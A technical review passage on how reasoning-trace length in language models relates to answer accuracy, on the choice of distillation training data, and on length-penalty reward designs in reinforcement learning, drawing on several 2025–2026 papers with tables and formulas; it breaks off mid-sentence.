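If length stands in for struggle, it should be a better guide to answer quality for models that write more when they struggle than for those that write at length out of habit. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) report such a contrast. They sampled three traces for each of 150 MATH-500 problems and sorted each model's 450 traces into ten equal groups by length. The table gives the average length in words and the share of correct answers for three of the four models.

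| Length group | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 141 words, 80.0% | 538 words, 84.4% | 483 words, 93.3% |
| 2 | 192 words, 91.1% | 709 words, 84.4% | 652 words, 100.0% |
| 3 | 246 words, 93.3% | 835 words, 80.0% | 1,013 words, 88.9% |
| 4 | 322 words, 93.3% | 972 words, 93.3% | 1,674 words, 77.8% |
| 5 | 403 words, 84.4% | 1,173 words, 80.0% | 2,043 words, 75.6% |
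| 6 | 534 words, 84.4% | 1,467 words, 73.3% | 2,412 words, 75.6% |
| 7 | 758 words, 84.4% | 1,877 words, 75.6% | 2,901 words, 71.1% |
| 8 | 1,359 words, 80.0% | 2,579 words, 66.7% | 3,887 words, 75.6% |
| 9 | 2,580 words, 62.2% | 3,613 words, 66.7% | 4,961 words, 68.9% |
| 10 (longest) | 4,525 words, 44.4% | 7,074 words, 73.3% | 8,898 words, 84.4% |

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% in the third and fourth groups and fell to 44.4% among its longest traces. QwQ's accuracy declined less steeply. Qwen3's fell from 100% in the second group to 68.9% in the ninth before recovering in the last, although Zhai and colleagues describe its curve as essentially flat. Each group has 45 traces, so one answer changes accuracy by 2.2 points, and the smaller movements mean little.

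Zhai and colleagues infer that a long trace from DeepSeek-R1 signals that the model is struggling, while QwQ and Qwen3 write long traces by default. A second experiment gives this some support. They cut correct traces short after each step and forced the model to answer. On MATH-500, an average of the last 69% of DeepSeek-R1's steps were unnecessary, compared with the last 91% for QwQ and Qwen3. These figures partly reflect how easy the problems were, because in most of the tests at least half the traces needed only their first step. At the hardest difficulty level, the unnecessary share was still 59% for DeepSeek-R1, 85% for QwQ and 83% for Qwen3.

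The contrast in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. The groups mix traces from different questions, so the groups with the longest traces contain more attempts at hard problems. The length limit may matter even more. Zhai and colleagues say they capped traces at 8,192 tokens, but Qwen3's longest group averaged 8,898 words, and a word takes at least one token, so the cap can't have applied to those traces as described. DeepSeek-R1's longest group averaged 4,525 words, and mathematical text of that length could well be about 8,000 tokens. If the cap cut off DeepSeek-R1's traces but not Qwen3's, unfinished attempts would explain part of DeepSeek-R1's collapse and part of the difference between the models.

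Feng and colleagues avoided the problem of mixed questions in their comparison, and they too found that the strength of the relation depends on the model. A length threshold that separates good traces from bad for one model may therefore be useless for another.

### Questions a model can partly solve

The relation also depends on how hard a question is for the model. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 responses to each GSM8K and MATH-500 question from three Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters). They called a question hard if the model got it right at most 25% of the time, easy if more than 75% of the time, and partially solvable in between.

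They expressed the length of each response relative to the model's correct responses to the same question:

$$z = \frac{\text{length} - \text{mean length of correct responses}}{\text{standard deviation of their lengths}}$$

If correct responses to a question average 4,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000, a response of 5,500 tokens has $z = 1.5$ and one of 3,000 has $z = -1$. These scores make response lengths comparable across questions that need different amounts of reasoning.

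On partially solvable questions, accuracy was highest when $z$ was near zero or slightly below it, and it fell for much shorter or much longer responses. Wrong answers therefore varied more in length than correct ones. This rise and fall in accuracy matches what Wu, Wang and colleagues' optimal-length model predicts. On easy questions, accuracy stayed high at nearly every length, dropping slightly for the longest responses, while on hard questions it stayed low throughout. Two Gemma 4 models and a distilled R1 model gave broadly similar curves, though some were less clear.

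Part of this pattern follows from how the researchers defined the groups. Depending on the model and dataset, the model got between 72% and 94% of the easy questions right all 64 times, so accuracy on those questions can't vary with length. Accuracy also has little room to vary on hard questions. The flat curves show that length doesn't help in choosing among a model's responses to easy or hard questions, but they don't show whether less reasoning would be enough for the easy ones or whether more would help with the hard ones.

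Feng and colleagues' results are compatible with this finding, although they saw the most consistent correlation between length and accuracy on the three hardest levels of competition problems. Those levels reflect difficulty for people, and problems that people find hard are often ones that a capable model solves only some of the time. They also excluded questions that a model always or never solved.

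With only four or eight responses to a question, a developer can't reliably tell whether shorter ones are more accurate. While developing a training method, He and colleagues split 16 responses to each question into a shorter and a longer half and recorded which half was more accurate. When the halves differed, repeating the comparison on a random 8 of the 16 gave the same result only about three-quarters of the time, and on a random 4 only about half the time.

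### What a length cap removes

A cap on length is a simple way to use length as a warning sign. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, tested caps of different sizes on 6,000 finished traces from Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. They discarded the traces that exceeded each cap and measured accuracy on the rest.

| Word limit | Traces discarded | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
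|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 73.2% | 64.5% |
| 16,000 | 13.2% | 76.4% | 66.2% |
| 12,000 | 34.3% | 80.6% | 71.7% |
| 10,000 | 44.3% | 82.9% | 68.0% |
| 8,000 | 55.7% | 71.9% | 54.4% |
| 5,000 | 78.3% | 45.7% | 35.9% |
| 2,000 | 99.8% | 10.0% | 6.7% |

Moderate caps of 10,000 or 12,000 words raised accuracy by 3.5 to 9.7 points, but severe caps made it collapse. The collapse is puzzling if shorter traces for the same problem are usually more accurate, because discarding long ones should then leave a better set. It may have come from counting every problem with no surviving trace as zero. The scores at 2,000 words equal exactly 3 and 2 problems out of 30, which is what would result if problems were counted this way and the few surviving traces were all correct. The AIME 2024 scores of a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, also fit this explanation. Under caps of 2,000, 5,000 and 8,000 words, they were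 0%, 13.3% and 53.3%, or 0, 4 and 16 problems out of 30.

If this reading is right, the severe caps removed every trace for the harder problems rather than leaving bad traces behind. The same thing happened to the hard question in the invented example of keeping the shortest half of a pool. The gains from moderate caps are then more impressive, because they came despite the loss of any problems that dropped out. The low scores also don't show what would happen if someone stopped a model at 2,000 words, since all these traces had run to completion.

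Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi mainly examined whether the pattern of backtracking predicted correctness better than length did. They had Qwen3-8B score each line of its own traces for how strongly it reconsidered earlier work. At a moderate threshold, at least 93% of correct traces contained some backtracking, so backtracking alone doesn't indicate failure. In AIME 2024 traces, it typically began after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones. Wrong traces were distinguished by continued backtracking, which made up 21% to 25% of the lines in the last twentieth of a trace, compared with 4% to 5% in correct ones. Wrong traces also had more than twice as many bursts, meaning groups of backtracks no more than 500 words apart.

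The same contrast in bursts appeared in 11 other combinations of model and dataset. This suggests that a model that corrects an early mistake and moves on is in a different state from one that is still changing course near the end. However, the averages pool traces from different problems, so some of the contrast probably comes from differences in problem difficulty. Feng and colleagues compared traces for the same question and found little or no relation between correctness and how early the first failed step came.

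Backtracking patterns were no better than length for filtering finished traces. A filter based on bursts reached 77.8% on AIME 2024 and 68.0% on AIME 2025, and one that counted backtracks reached 79.2% and 69.4%. The 12,000-word cap beat both while discarding fewer traces. The comparison favours the cap somewhat, because it is the best of several that the researchers tried on the same problems, whereas they tested the filters on problems held out from training. Even so, the result is a useful check on the claim that length is only a substitute, because a substitute that is easy to measure can work as well in practice as an imperfect measurement of what it stands in for.

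Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found backtracking patterns more useful early in a trace, when its final length is still unknown. After 2,000 words, their filter flagged about a quarter of the traces as likely failures. Accuracy among the remaining traces barely changed (73.5% and 64.5%), so at that stage the filter did little more than avoid the damage caused by a severe cap.

### Proofs

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with a short final answer that a program can check. A model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and a short trace that skips a justification is still marked correct if its final answer is right. Proofs are a stricter test because one missing or invalid step makes the whole proof wrong.

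Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, gave ten models 200 proof problems, from junior high school to undergraduate level. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the proofs, and its grades closely matched human grades on a sample. For the four models with visible reasoning, the researchers compared average reasoning length with accuracy across branches such as geometry, algebra and probability. They found no clear relation, and branches with longer reasoning often had lower accuracy.

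This is weak evidence about length. Each model made only one attempt per problem, so we can't compare its shorter and longer traces on the same problem, and a branch can have both long traces and low scores because its problems are hard. The four models also solved fewer than 25% of the problems, and they date from early 2025. The result counts against the idea that writing more is enough to produce a valid proof, but it can't show whether a model's shorter attempts are better than its longer ones.

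Vague arguments and incomplete proofs were among the four most common errors, along with invalid deductions and unstated assumptions. Where the argument was vague or the proof incomplete, the model had left out something the proof needed, so a preference for brevity could do harm that checking only the final answer would miss.

Asking models to take more care did not reliably fix the problem. When the researchers told the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 to draft a proof, check every step and correct any errors, its score fell from 37.0% to 36.0%. Telling it to argue rigorously and prove any advanced theorem it used lowered the score to 32.5%, and combining the two instructions gave 37.5%. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5 improved from 24.5% to 29.0% with the combined instructions. The benefit of checking evidently depends on whether the model can recognize and repair its own mistakes, and that can't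 be judged from the length of a trace or the number of checks in it.

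## Why the training experiments disagree

The experiments on training data seem to contradict each other. In SELECT2REASON, student models did best when trained on the longest traces, but in the S1-short experiment, training on the shortest traces worked as well as training on the longest, or slightly better. Much of the conflict comes from conflating choosing questions whose answers run long with choosing the longer of several answers to the same question.

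### Choosing questions and choosing answers

*Open Thoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) tested both choices in one project, with more than 1,000 experiments to find a good recipe for reasoning data. Each run fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples and scored it on eight tests of maths, coding and science. The researchers developed separate training sets for the three subjects, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning traces.

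To choose questions by length, they had a small conventional model answer each one and kept those that drew the longest responses. The filter therefore never measured the traces the student learned from. The table gives average scores on all eight tests, with standard errors.

| Questions kept | Maths data | Science data | Code data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest responses from GPT-4.1-mini | 41.9 ± 0.3 | 35.9 ± 0.4 | 40.5 ± 0.3 |
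| Longest responses from GPT-4.1-nano | 39.4 ± 0.3 | 35.6 ± 0.3 | 42.2 ± 0.4 |
| Longest responses from GPT-4o-mini | 6.8 ± 0.3 | 34.9 ± 0.3 | 40.8 ± 0.5 |
| Rated hardest by GPT-4o-mini | 35.5 ± 0.5 | 33.5 ± 0.4 | 43.0 ± 0.5 |
| Random | 35.2 ± 0.5 | 33.8 ± 0.4 | 39.7 ± 0.5 |

Choosing questions by the length of GPT-4.1-mini's responses worked best for maths and science, where it beat random selection by 6.7 and 2.1 points. For code, choosing the questions rated hardest worked best overall, but the gain came from the maths and science tests. On the coding tests alone, random selection scored 28.6 and the hardest questions 27.7. The score of 6.8 is a reason to be cautious about relying on one model's response lengths. That run may have failed for technical reasons, or GPT-4o-mini's longest responses may have come from defective questions.

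The researchers sampled 16 traces for each of about 3,950 questions (63,200 traces in all) and kept either the 8 shortest or the 8 longest per question.

| Answers kept | Maths data | Science data | Code data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest 8 of 16 | 41.1 ± 0.4 | 36.2 ± 0.5 | 42.0 ± 0.5 |
| Longest 8 of 16 | 40.5 ± 0.5 | 37.5 ± 0.3 | 41.0 ± 0.4 |
| Random half | 41.6 ± 0.4 | 36.5 ± 0.4 | 39.8 ± 0.4 |
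| Judged correct by GPT-4o-mini | 40.0 ± 0.5 | 35.6 ± 0.5 | 40.7 ± 0.4 |
| All 63,200 | 41.9 ± 0.4 | 38.3 ± 0.4 | 42.2 ± 0.5 |

Length mattered much less here. In maths, training on the shortest answers and training on the longest gave scores 0.6 points apart, less than the standard error of the difference (about 0.64). For science, selecting the longest answers was the best filter, 1.3 points ahead of selecting the shortest. But on the science tests alone it tied with a random half of the answers at 48.8, so its lead over random selection came from the maths and coding tests. No filter clearly beat using all the answers, although that set was twice as large. A text classifier for code came closest, at 42.3 ± 0.5. Guha and colleagues dropped answer filtering from their recipe.

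The code results suggest that even these small differences are less certain than the standard errors imply. Training on the shortest answers beat training on a random half by 2.2 points, and training on the longest beat it by 1.2. Length probably doesn't explain both gains, since a random half mixes short and long answers. A similar recipe from an earlier stage of the project, also with 16 answers per question, scored 41.3 instead of 39.8. Repeating a training run probably changes the score by a point or more.

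The test also compared sets that differed less in length, because it kept 8 answers out of 16, while Hassid and colleagues kept the single shortest or longest of ten for S1-short. But their 7B student also scored about the same in maths whether it was trained on short or random traces, so the two experiments agree for students of this size.

### Equally good selections with different lengths

If long traces help because they come from harder questions, other ways of finding hard questions should work too. Li, Emad and colleagues (2025), in *NaturalThoughts*, tested several with DeepSeek-R1 traces for questions from many academic fields. They favoured long traces by keeping each one with probability

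$$p = \left(\frac{\text{length}}{5{,}000}\right)^{2.5}$$

A 2,500-token trace has an 18% chance of being kept, compared with 2% for a 1,000-token trace. Another selection kept questions on which R1 and the conventional model Llama-3.3-70B gave different answers, taking the difference as a sign that the question was hard. A third favoured traces with five to eight distinct reasoning strategies, such as checking, backtracking or exploring alternatives. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on 10,000 examples.

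| Selection | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.6% | 61.3% | 57.8% | 28.8% |
| Long traces | 39.1% | 63.5% | 58.6% | 28.8% |
| Models disagree | 39.7% | 61.9% | 59.1% | 29.7% |
| Varied strategies | 38.8% | 63.5% | 58.2% | 28.8% |
| Low verbosity | 37.0% | 59.1% | 54.8% | 26.7% |

The three best selections averaged between 47.3% and 47.6%, compared with 46.4% for random selection, but their traces had different length distributions. The set with varied strategies did better than the random set even though its traces were almost the same lengths. Li, Emad and colleagues conclude that length is hard to outperform as a selection rule but is not the only cause of the gains.

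The advantage over random selection is only about a point, and it was not consistent. With 500,000 examples, the disagreement set scored below the random set on all four tests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 10,000 examples, random selection scored higher than the long traces on GPQA-Diamond (41.8% to 40.0%) but lower on SuperGPQA (31.2% to 33.5%).

A further experiment matched trace length to difficulty. The student trained on full traces for questions on which the two models disagreed, and on R1's final answers alone for the rest. Only 36% of the examples had a full trace, yet the student scored 38.9% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 37.6% for a student trained on full traces throughout. Long traces for the easier questions evidently added little. The student trained on the mix also gave 13% shorter responses when the researchers told it to think carefully.

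### Long overall and long for the question

Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, came closest to separating traces that are long because the problem is hard from those that are long because the reasoning wandered. They collected traces from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b for the same 500,000 or so maths problems and kept only those with correct answers. R1's traces were longer and branched more often. About 33% of their steps proposed a new approach, compared with 23% for gpt-oss-120b. All four student models scored higher when trained on the gpt-oss-120b traces, by 4.8 to 21 points on average across five maths tests.

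The two teachers may differ in other ways, so the researchers also removed different portions of the R1 data and retrained two of the students. One rule measured the share of steps that contained words such as "perhaps", "another" or "alternatively". A second compared each R1 trace with the gpt-oss-120b trace for the same problem:

$$\text{relative excess} = \frac{\text{R1 steps} - \text{gpt-oss steps}}{\text{R1 steps}}$$

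If R1 took 240 steps and gpt-oss-120b took 60, the excess is 0.75. If they took 400 and 300, it is 0.25. The rule would therefore remove the 240-step trace before the 400-step one, whereas a rule based on total length would remove the 400-step trace first.

| Traces removed | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, 96,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 49.5% | 54.9% |
| 20% with the most branching words | 59.4% | 51.2% | 58.0% |
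| 20% with the fewest branching words | 56.4% | 49.0% | 54.5% |
| 20% with the largest relative excess | 58.4% | 49.7% | 56.4% |
| 20% longest overall | 54.5% | 44.4% | 48.4% |

Removing the longest traces overall from the training data lowered scores by 2.9 to 6.5 points. Removing the traces that were longest relative to gpt-oss-120b's trace for the same problem raised scores by 0.2 to 1.5 points. Both rules use length, but only the second accounts for the problem's difficulty. Li, Xi and colleagues present this relative excess length as a measure of branching, but it equally measures length for a given problem.

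Removing the traces with the most branching words worked better still, with gains of 1.7 to 3.1 points. Removing the traces with the fewest branching words lowered scores slightly. The failed-step fraction predicted wrong answers when models answered questions, and these results suggest that a related property also makes traces worse for training. Branching words are only a rough proxy for failed steps, because a trace can use "perhaps" without abandoning a line of reasoning.

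In another test, the researchers deleted a random 10% of the steps in every trace. This hurt models trained on gpt-oss-120b's traces more than those trained on R1's, and some of the R1-trained models' scores rose. Many of R1's steps were therefore unnecessary, although all its traces had reached the right answer.

These results don't show that a student model learns more from R1's shorter traces than from its longer ones for the same problem. Removing a trace here also removed its problem from the R1 data, so the drop in performance from removing the longest 20% may reflect the loss of hard problems.

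### Removing wrong answers

Filtering for correctness can also change the mix of questions, because a model gets fewer hard questions right. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) had a reasoning model write new traces for the 1,000 questions in s1, then shortened each trace according to how much of it a conventional model needed to reach the answer. A student trained on all 1,000 shortened traces scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on the 2025 HMMT contest. A student trained only on the 421 with correct answers scored 43.3% and 33.3%.

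The correctness filter mostly discarded long traces on hard problems, and the standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300. Fan and colleagues infer that models can still learn useful habits from wrong traces, such as breaking a problem down and checking intermediate steps.

The scores only weakly support that conclusion. The filtered set was less than half the size of the full one, so the student also had less to learn from. Each score also appears to come from a single attempt at 30 problems. In the paper's main results, which average 16 attempts per problem, the full method scored 59.4% on AIME 2025 and 32.7% on HMMT, slightly below the 33.3% that the student trained on correct traces alone scored on HMMT. The change in the data is therefore better established than its effect on the student.

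*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test. They sampled 16 traces for each of 3,000 maths problems from Qwen3-4B with its extended thinking turned off, which gave 22,222 traces with correct answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. They then trained separate copies of four student models on each set. On five maths tests, students trained on wrong traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct traces. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 43.2% with wrong traces and 42.8% with correct ones, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 26.7% with wrong traces and 29.2% with correct ones.

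The two sets drew on the same 3,000 problems in different proportions. A problem that the teacher solved 15 times out of 16 contributed 15 correct traces and one wrong one, while a problem that it solved once contributed one correct trace and 15 wrong ones. The wrong traces therefore came disproportionately from harder problems. If models learn more from hard problems, that could have offset some of the harm from the errors. The researchers also note that many wrong traces were nearly right, such as one that had the right pattern for a long product but started it at the wrong term. Their result doesn't extend to traces in which the reasoning collapsed.

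It does agree with Du and colleagues' finding about 50 wrong solutions. It also agrees with an earlier study, described in Yu and colleagues' survey, in which disrupting the structure of traces did more damage than corrupting their content. Together, these results make it less likely that errors in the S1-long or OpenThoughts data determined which length performed better.

### Tokens, teachers and the training loss

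Longer traces give the student more tokens to learn from, and few experiments correct for this. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) partly corrects for it. An 8B student's average score was 3.66% higher after training on traces rewritten as attempts, each followed by a short summary of what the attempt established, than after training on the raw traces. When every word of the summaries was replaced with a meaningless placeholder and the length was kept the same, the gain was 1.69%. Extra length therefore explains at most about half of the improvement, and perhaps less, because the placeholder version still divided the reasoning into attempts.

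The student's performance also depends on which part of a trace it is trained on. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) cut traces to 200 steps by keeping the beginning, the end, or some of both. Training on one of these shortened versions produced a better student than training on the full traces, so a long trace can evidently contain a large section that adds nothing.

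The choice of teacher can easily matter more than whether the student trains on its short or long answers. When Guha and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-R1 with QwQ-32B as the teacher, the average score rose by 2.6 points with maths data, though QwQ-32B is the weaker model on several of the tests. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus produced a student 11 points worse than R1's. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired 11 teachers with five students on the same 5,000 problems and found that results depended heavily on the pairing.

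Even the formula for the training loss can reverse the result. The standard loss for a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the student gives it. Some researchers prefer $-p$. The two are related by

$$\nabla(-\log p) = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla(-p)$$

where $\nabla$ is the gradient that determines how training adjusts the model. Compared with $-p$, the standard loss pushes 50 times as hard on a token with a 2% probability but only twice as hard on one with a 50% probability. It therefore puts more weight on surprising tokens, which are common where a long trace changes direction.

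Yu, Liang and colleagues compared the two losses on three sets of traces with different average lengths. The shortest set came from a public collection of worked solutions. Qwen3-4B generated the other two, one with extended thinking off and one with it on. The table gives average accuracy on five maths tests, with the standard loss first and $-p$ second.

| Student | 426 tokens | 1,337 tokens | 9,062 tokens |
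|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 22.8% / 37.4% | 42.8% / 44.1% | 45.6% / 40.5% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 29.3% / 43.0% | 47.5% / 48.4% | 56.1% / 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9% / 33.9% | 39.2% / 39.6% | 46.4% / 17.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13.3% / 21.8% | 29.2% / 29.6% | 30.3% / 23.3% |

All four students did best when trained on the longest traces with the standard loss, but on the medium ones with $-p$. The choice of loss probably doesn't explain the older disagreements, since the standard loss is much more common, but these results show that the best trace length depends partly on how the student is trained.

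### What each experiment held fixed

The table lists the main experiments and what differed between the training sets they compared. Within each row, the researchers trained copies of the same student model or models.

| Experiment | Questions | Correctness | Total tokens | Teacher | Student size | What did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1-short | Same | Not controlled | Differed | Same | 7B, 32B | Short, slightly |
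| 50-problem experiment | Same | All correct | Differed | Same | 32B | Longer, slightly |
| Guha and colleagues, choosing answers | Same | Not controlled | Differed | Same | 7B | No consistent winner |
| *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* | Same | All correct | Several amounts | Different | 8B | Long |
| SELECT2REASON | Different | All correct | Differed | Same | 7B | Long |
| s1, longest 1,000 | Different | Not controlled | Differed | Same | 32B | Random in maths, long in science |
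| Guha and colleagues, choosing questions | Different | Not controlled | Differed | Same | 7B | Questions with long responses (maths, science) |
| Li, Emad and colleagues | Different | Not controlled | Differed | Same | 7B, 8B | Long and two other selections |
| Li, Xi and colleagues, removing traces | Different | All correct | Equal training steps | Same | 7B, 8B | Fewer branches; keeping the longest |
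| Fan and colleagues, correctness filter | Different | Varied on purpose | Differed | Same | 4B | Unfiltered |
| Yu, Liang and colleagues, flawed traces | Same pool, different mix | Varied on purpose | Differed | Same | 1.7B to 8B | Nearly equal |

None of these experiments varied only length, but when the questions and the teacher were the same, length had small effects in both directions. S1-short beat random traces by 1.6 points for the larger student, longer traces did better by up to 3.6 points in the 50-problem experiment, and Guha and colleagues found gaps of 0.6 to 1.3 points between the shortest and longest answers. Most of the large effects came from changing the questions or the teacher. The results for S1-short and SELECT2REASON are compatible because hard questions can make better training data even if the longest answer to each question does not.

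Difficulty doesn't explain everything, though. Guha and colleagues found that training on the maths questions GPT-4o-mini rated hardest worked no better than training on random ones, while in SELECT2REASON training on the hardest questions worked almost as well as training on the longest traces. One set of ratings may have been poor, or response length may capture something else about a question, such as how many steps it needs. Yu, Liang and colleagues also trained 8B and 14B students only on problems that each student could already solve at least seven times out of eight. These students improved about as much as students trained on 3,000 random problems, which is hard to explain if difficult questions matter most.

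The results for s1 don't fit the pattern either. Its 1,000 longest examples should also have come from harder questions, yet training on them gave slightly worse maths results than training on random examples. This could be noise, since there were so few examples and AIME has only 30 problems.

The effect of applying a length cutoff to the whole dataset is also unsettled. SEER's cutoff usually discards at least a quarter of the data and did little harm, but when Li, Xi and colleagues removed the longest 20% of R1's traces, scores fell by several points. This may be because SEER's students could already reason, while the R1 students were learning extended reasoning mainly from the traces, but nobody has tested both kinds of student with the same cutoff.

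The evidence on small students conflicts more directly. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, students of up to 3 billion parameters did better after training on short traces, but the short and long traces came from different teachers. Yu, Liang and colleagues used only Qwen3-4B as the teacher and found a similar split. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 26.5% after training on traces written with extended thinking off and 20.9% with it on, while Qwen3-4B-Base scored 42.8% with it off and 46.5% with it on.

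*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) reports nearly the opposite on 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning problems. The 0.5B student did better with the teacher that wrote long traces, even when the researchers capped the student's output at 128 tokens, while the 7B student did better with the short-trace teacher, even with a cap of 4,000. The 1.5B and 3B students did better with the long-trace teacher once the cap reached 1,024 tokens, but by less than a point. The tasks and teachers differ from those in the maths studies, so a developer can't choose a trace length from student size alone.

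## Does rewarding brevity make models skip necessary work?

A model can be made concise by fine-tuning it on short traces or by adding a length penalty to the reward in reinforcement learning. Much of a long trace is repetition, which can be removed without harm. But most length penalties count tokens regardless of what they do. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) argues that these penalties treat every reasoning step as equally valuable, although a few steps contribute most of the progress towards an answer. A model trained with such a penalty might drop a useful check along with the repetition.

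### Four ways to reward brevity

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, penalize length only when the answer is correct:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z) & \text{if correct} \\ 0 & \text{if wrong} \end{cases} \qquad z = \frac{\text{length} - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The mean and standard deviation come from the correct attempts at the same question. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ keeps the penalty between 0 and $\alpha$, with $\alpha < 1$, so any correct answer earns more than any wrong one. Comparing lengths only within a question keeps the penalty from falling mainly on hard questions. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) lists a mismatch between penalty and difficulty among the reasons simpler length penalties often lower accuracy.

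Moonshot's reward for Kimi k1.5 compares each attempt with the shortest and longest attempts at the same question, including wrong ones. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, write it as

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta\lambda & \text{if correct} \\ \beta\min(0, \lambda) & \text{if wrong} \end{cases} \qquad \lambda = 0.5 - \frac{\text{length} - \text{shortest}}{\text{longest} - \text{shortest}}$$

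A correct answer gets a bonus if it is short and a deduction if it is long. A wrong answer never gets a bonus, and its deduction grows with its length.

A hard limit is simpler. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, cut off every attempt after $L$ tokens and then check the answer:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if a correct answer appears within } L \text{ tokens} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

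Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, instead state a target length in the prompt and penalize any departure from it:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|\text{target} - \text{length}|$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The table shows scores for three invented attempts at one question. The scores use $\alpha = 0.4$ for the penalty that applies only to correct answers, $\beta = 0.4$ for the relative reward, a limit and a target of 4,000 tokens, and $\alpha = 0.0001$ for the target.

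| Attempt | Correct answers only | Relative to other attempts | Hard limit | Stated target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.89 | 1.20 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Correct, 6,000 tokens | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Wrong, 8,000 tokens | 0 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.40 |

For the first column, the two correct attempts average 4,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 2,000, so $z$ is −1 and +1, and the penalties are 0.11 and 0.29. For the second, $\lambda$ is 0.5, −0.17 and −0.5. If the wrong attempt had stopped after 3,000 tokens, it would have received 0 instead of −0.20 under the relative reward, and still 0 under the penalty on correct answers. The two correct attempts score the same under the stated target because each misses it by 2,000 tokens.

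Under these scores, a model can also gain by skipping useful work. Suppose the 6,000-token attempt is longer because it includes a check that catches and fixes every mistake. With the check, the model scores 0.71 each time. Without it, the model scores 0.89 when it is right, so the check raises the average score only if it corrects more than one attempt in five. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold falls to about one in 20.

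Arora and Zanette prove that, in an idealized setting, the model that maximizes their reward is still perfectly accurate. The proof assumes that the model can learn to answer every question correctly. Such a model doesn't need checks that only sometimes help, but real models have to trade accuracy against length.

### How much accuracy the rewards cost

Arora and Zanette trained DeepSeek's 7B distilled R1 model on 3,200 maths problems for 100 steps, with penalties of different strengths.

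| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6%, 1,626 tokens | 93.3%, 4,044 tokens | 55.7%, 13,173 tokens |
| No length penalty | 93.6%, 1,346 tokens | 92.7%, 3,340 tokens | 53.7%, 11,725 tokens |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 91.7%, 813 tokens | 92.1%, 2,824 tokens | 51.3%, 10,893 tokens |
| $\alpha = 0.2$ | 88.9%, 249 tokens | 88.3%, 1,978 tokens | 53.3%, 9,209 tokens |
| $\alpha = 0.4$ | 82.3%, 106 tokens | 83.3%, 1,719 tokens | 51.3%, 9,832 tokens |

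Mild penalties saved many tokens with little loss of accuracy. The strongest penalty reduced accuracy most on the easiest test. Compared with training without a penalty, it cut output on grade-school problems by 92% and accuracy by 11 points. On AIME, it cut output by 16% and accuracy by 2.4 points, which is less than one problem out of 30. This is probably because nearly every attempt at an easy question is correct, so the attempts differ in reward only through their length. On hard questions, differences in reward still depend mostly on whether the answer is right.

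Hou and colleagues lowered their token limit from 4,000 to 3,000 and then 2,000. QwQ-32B's average output on four maths tests fell by about half, from 8,763 tokens to 4,494, and its average accuracy fell from 85.6% to 82.4%. Accuracy fell further on AIME 2024, from 78.8% to 72.5%. The 1.5B distilled R1 model's output fell by two-thirds, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 56.8% to 57.4%. But that model had no earlier reinforcement learning, which can raise accuracy by itself and so hide any loss caused by the limit.

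Part of QwQ's loss comes from how Hou and colleagues chose the final model. They accepted a relative drop of up to 10% on older AIME problems and then took the version with the shortest output. They also note that the trained models exceed the limit on hard problems. QwQ used 7,631 tokens on AIME problems after training with a 2,000-token limit, so it could still reason at length, though less successfully than before.

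### Why training can collapse

Length penalties sometimes make a model's traces and accuracy shrink together until it barely reasons. The cause appears to lie partly in GRPO's scoring formula, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for a question. When every attempt at a question is correct, the rewards differ only because of the length penalty, and the division cancels the penalty's strength. If the rewards are spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1, the shortest attempt scores

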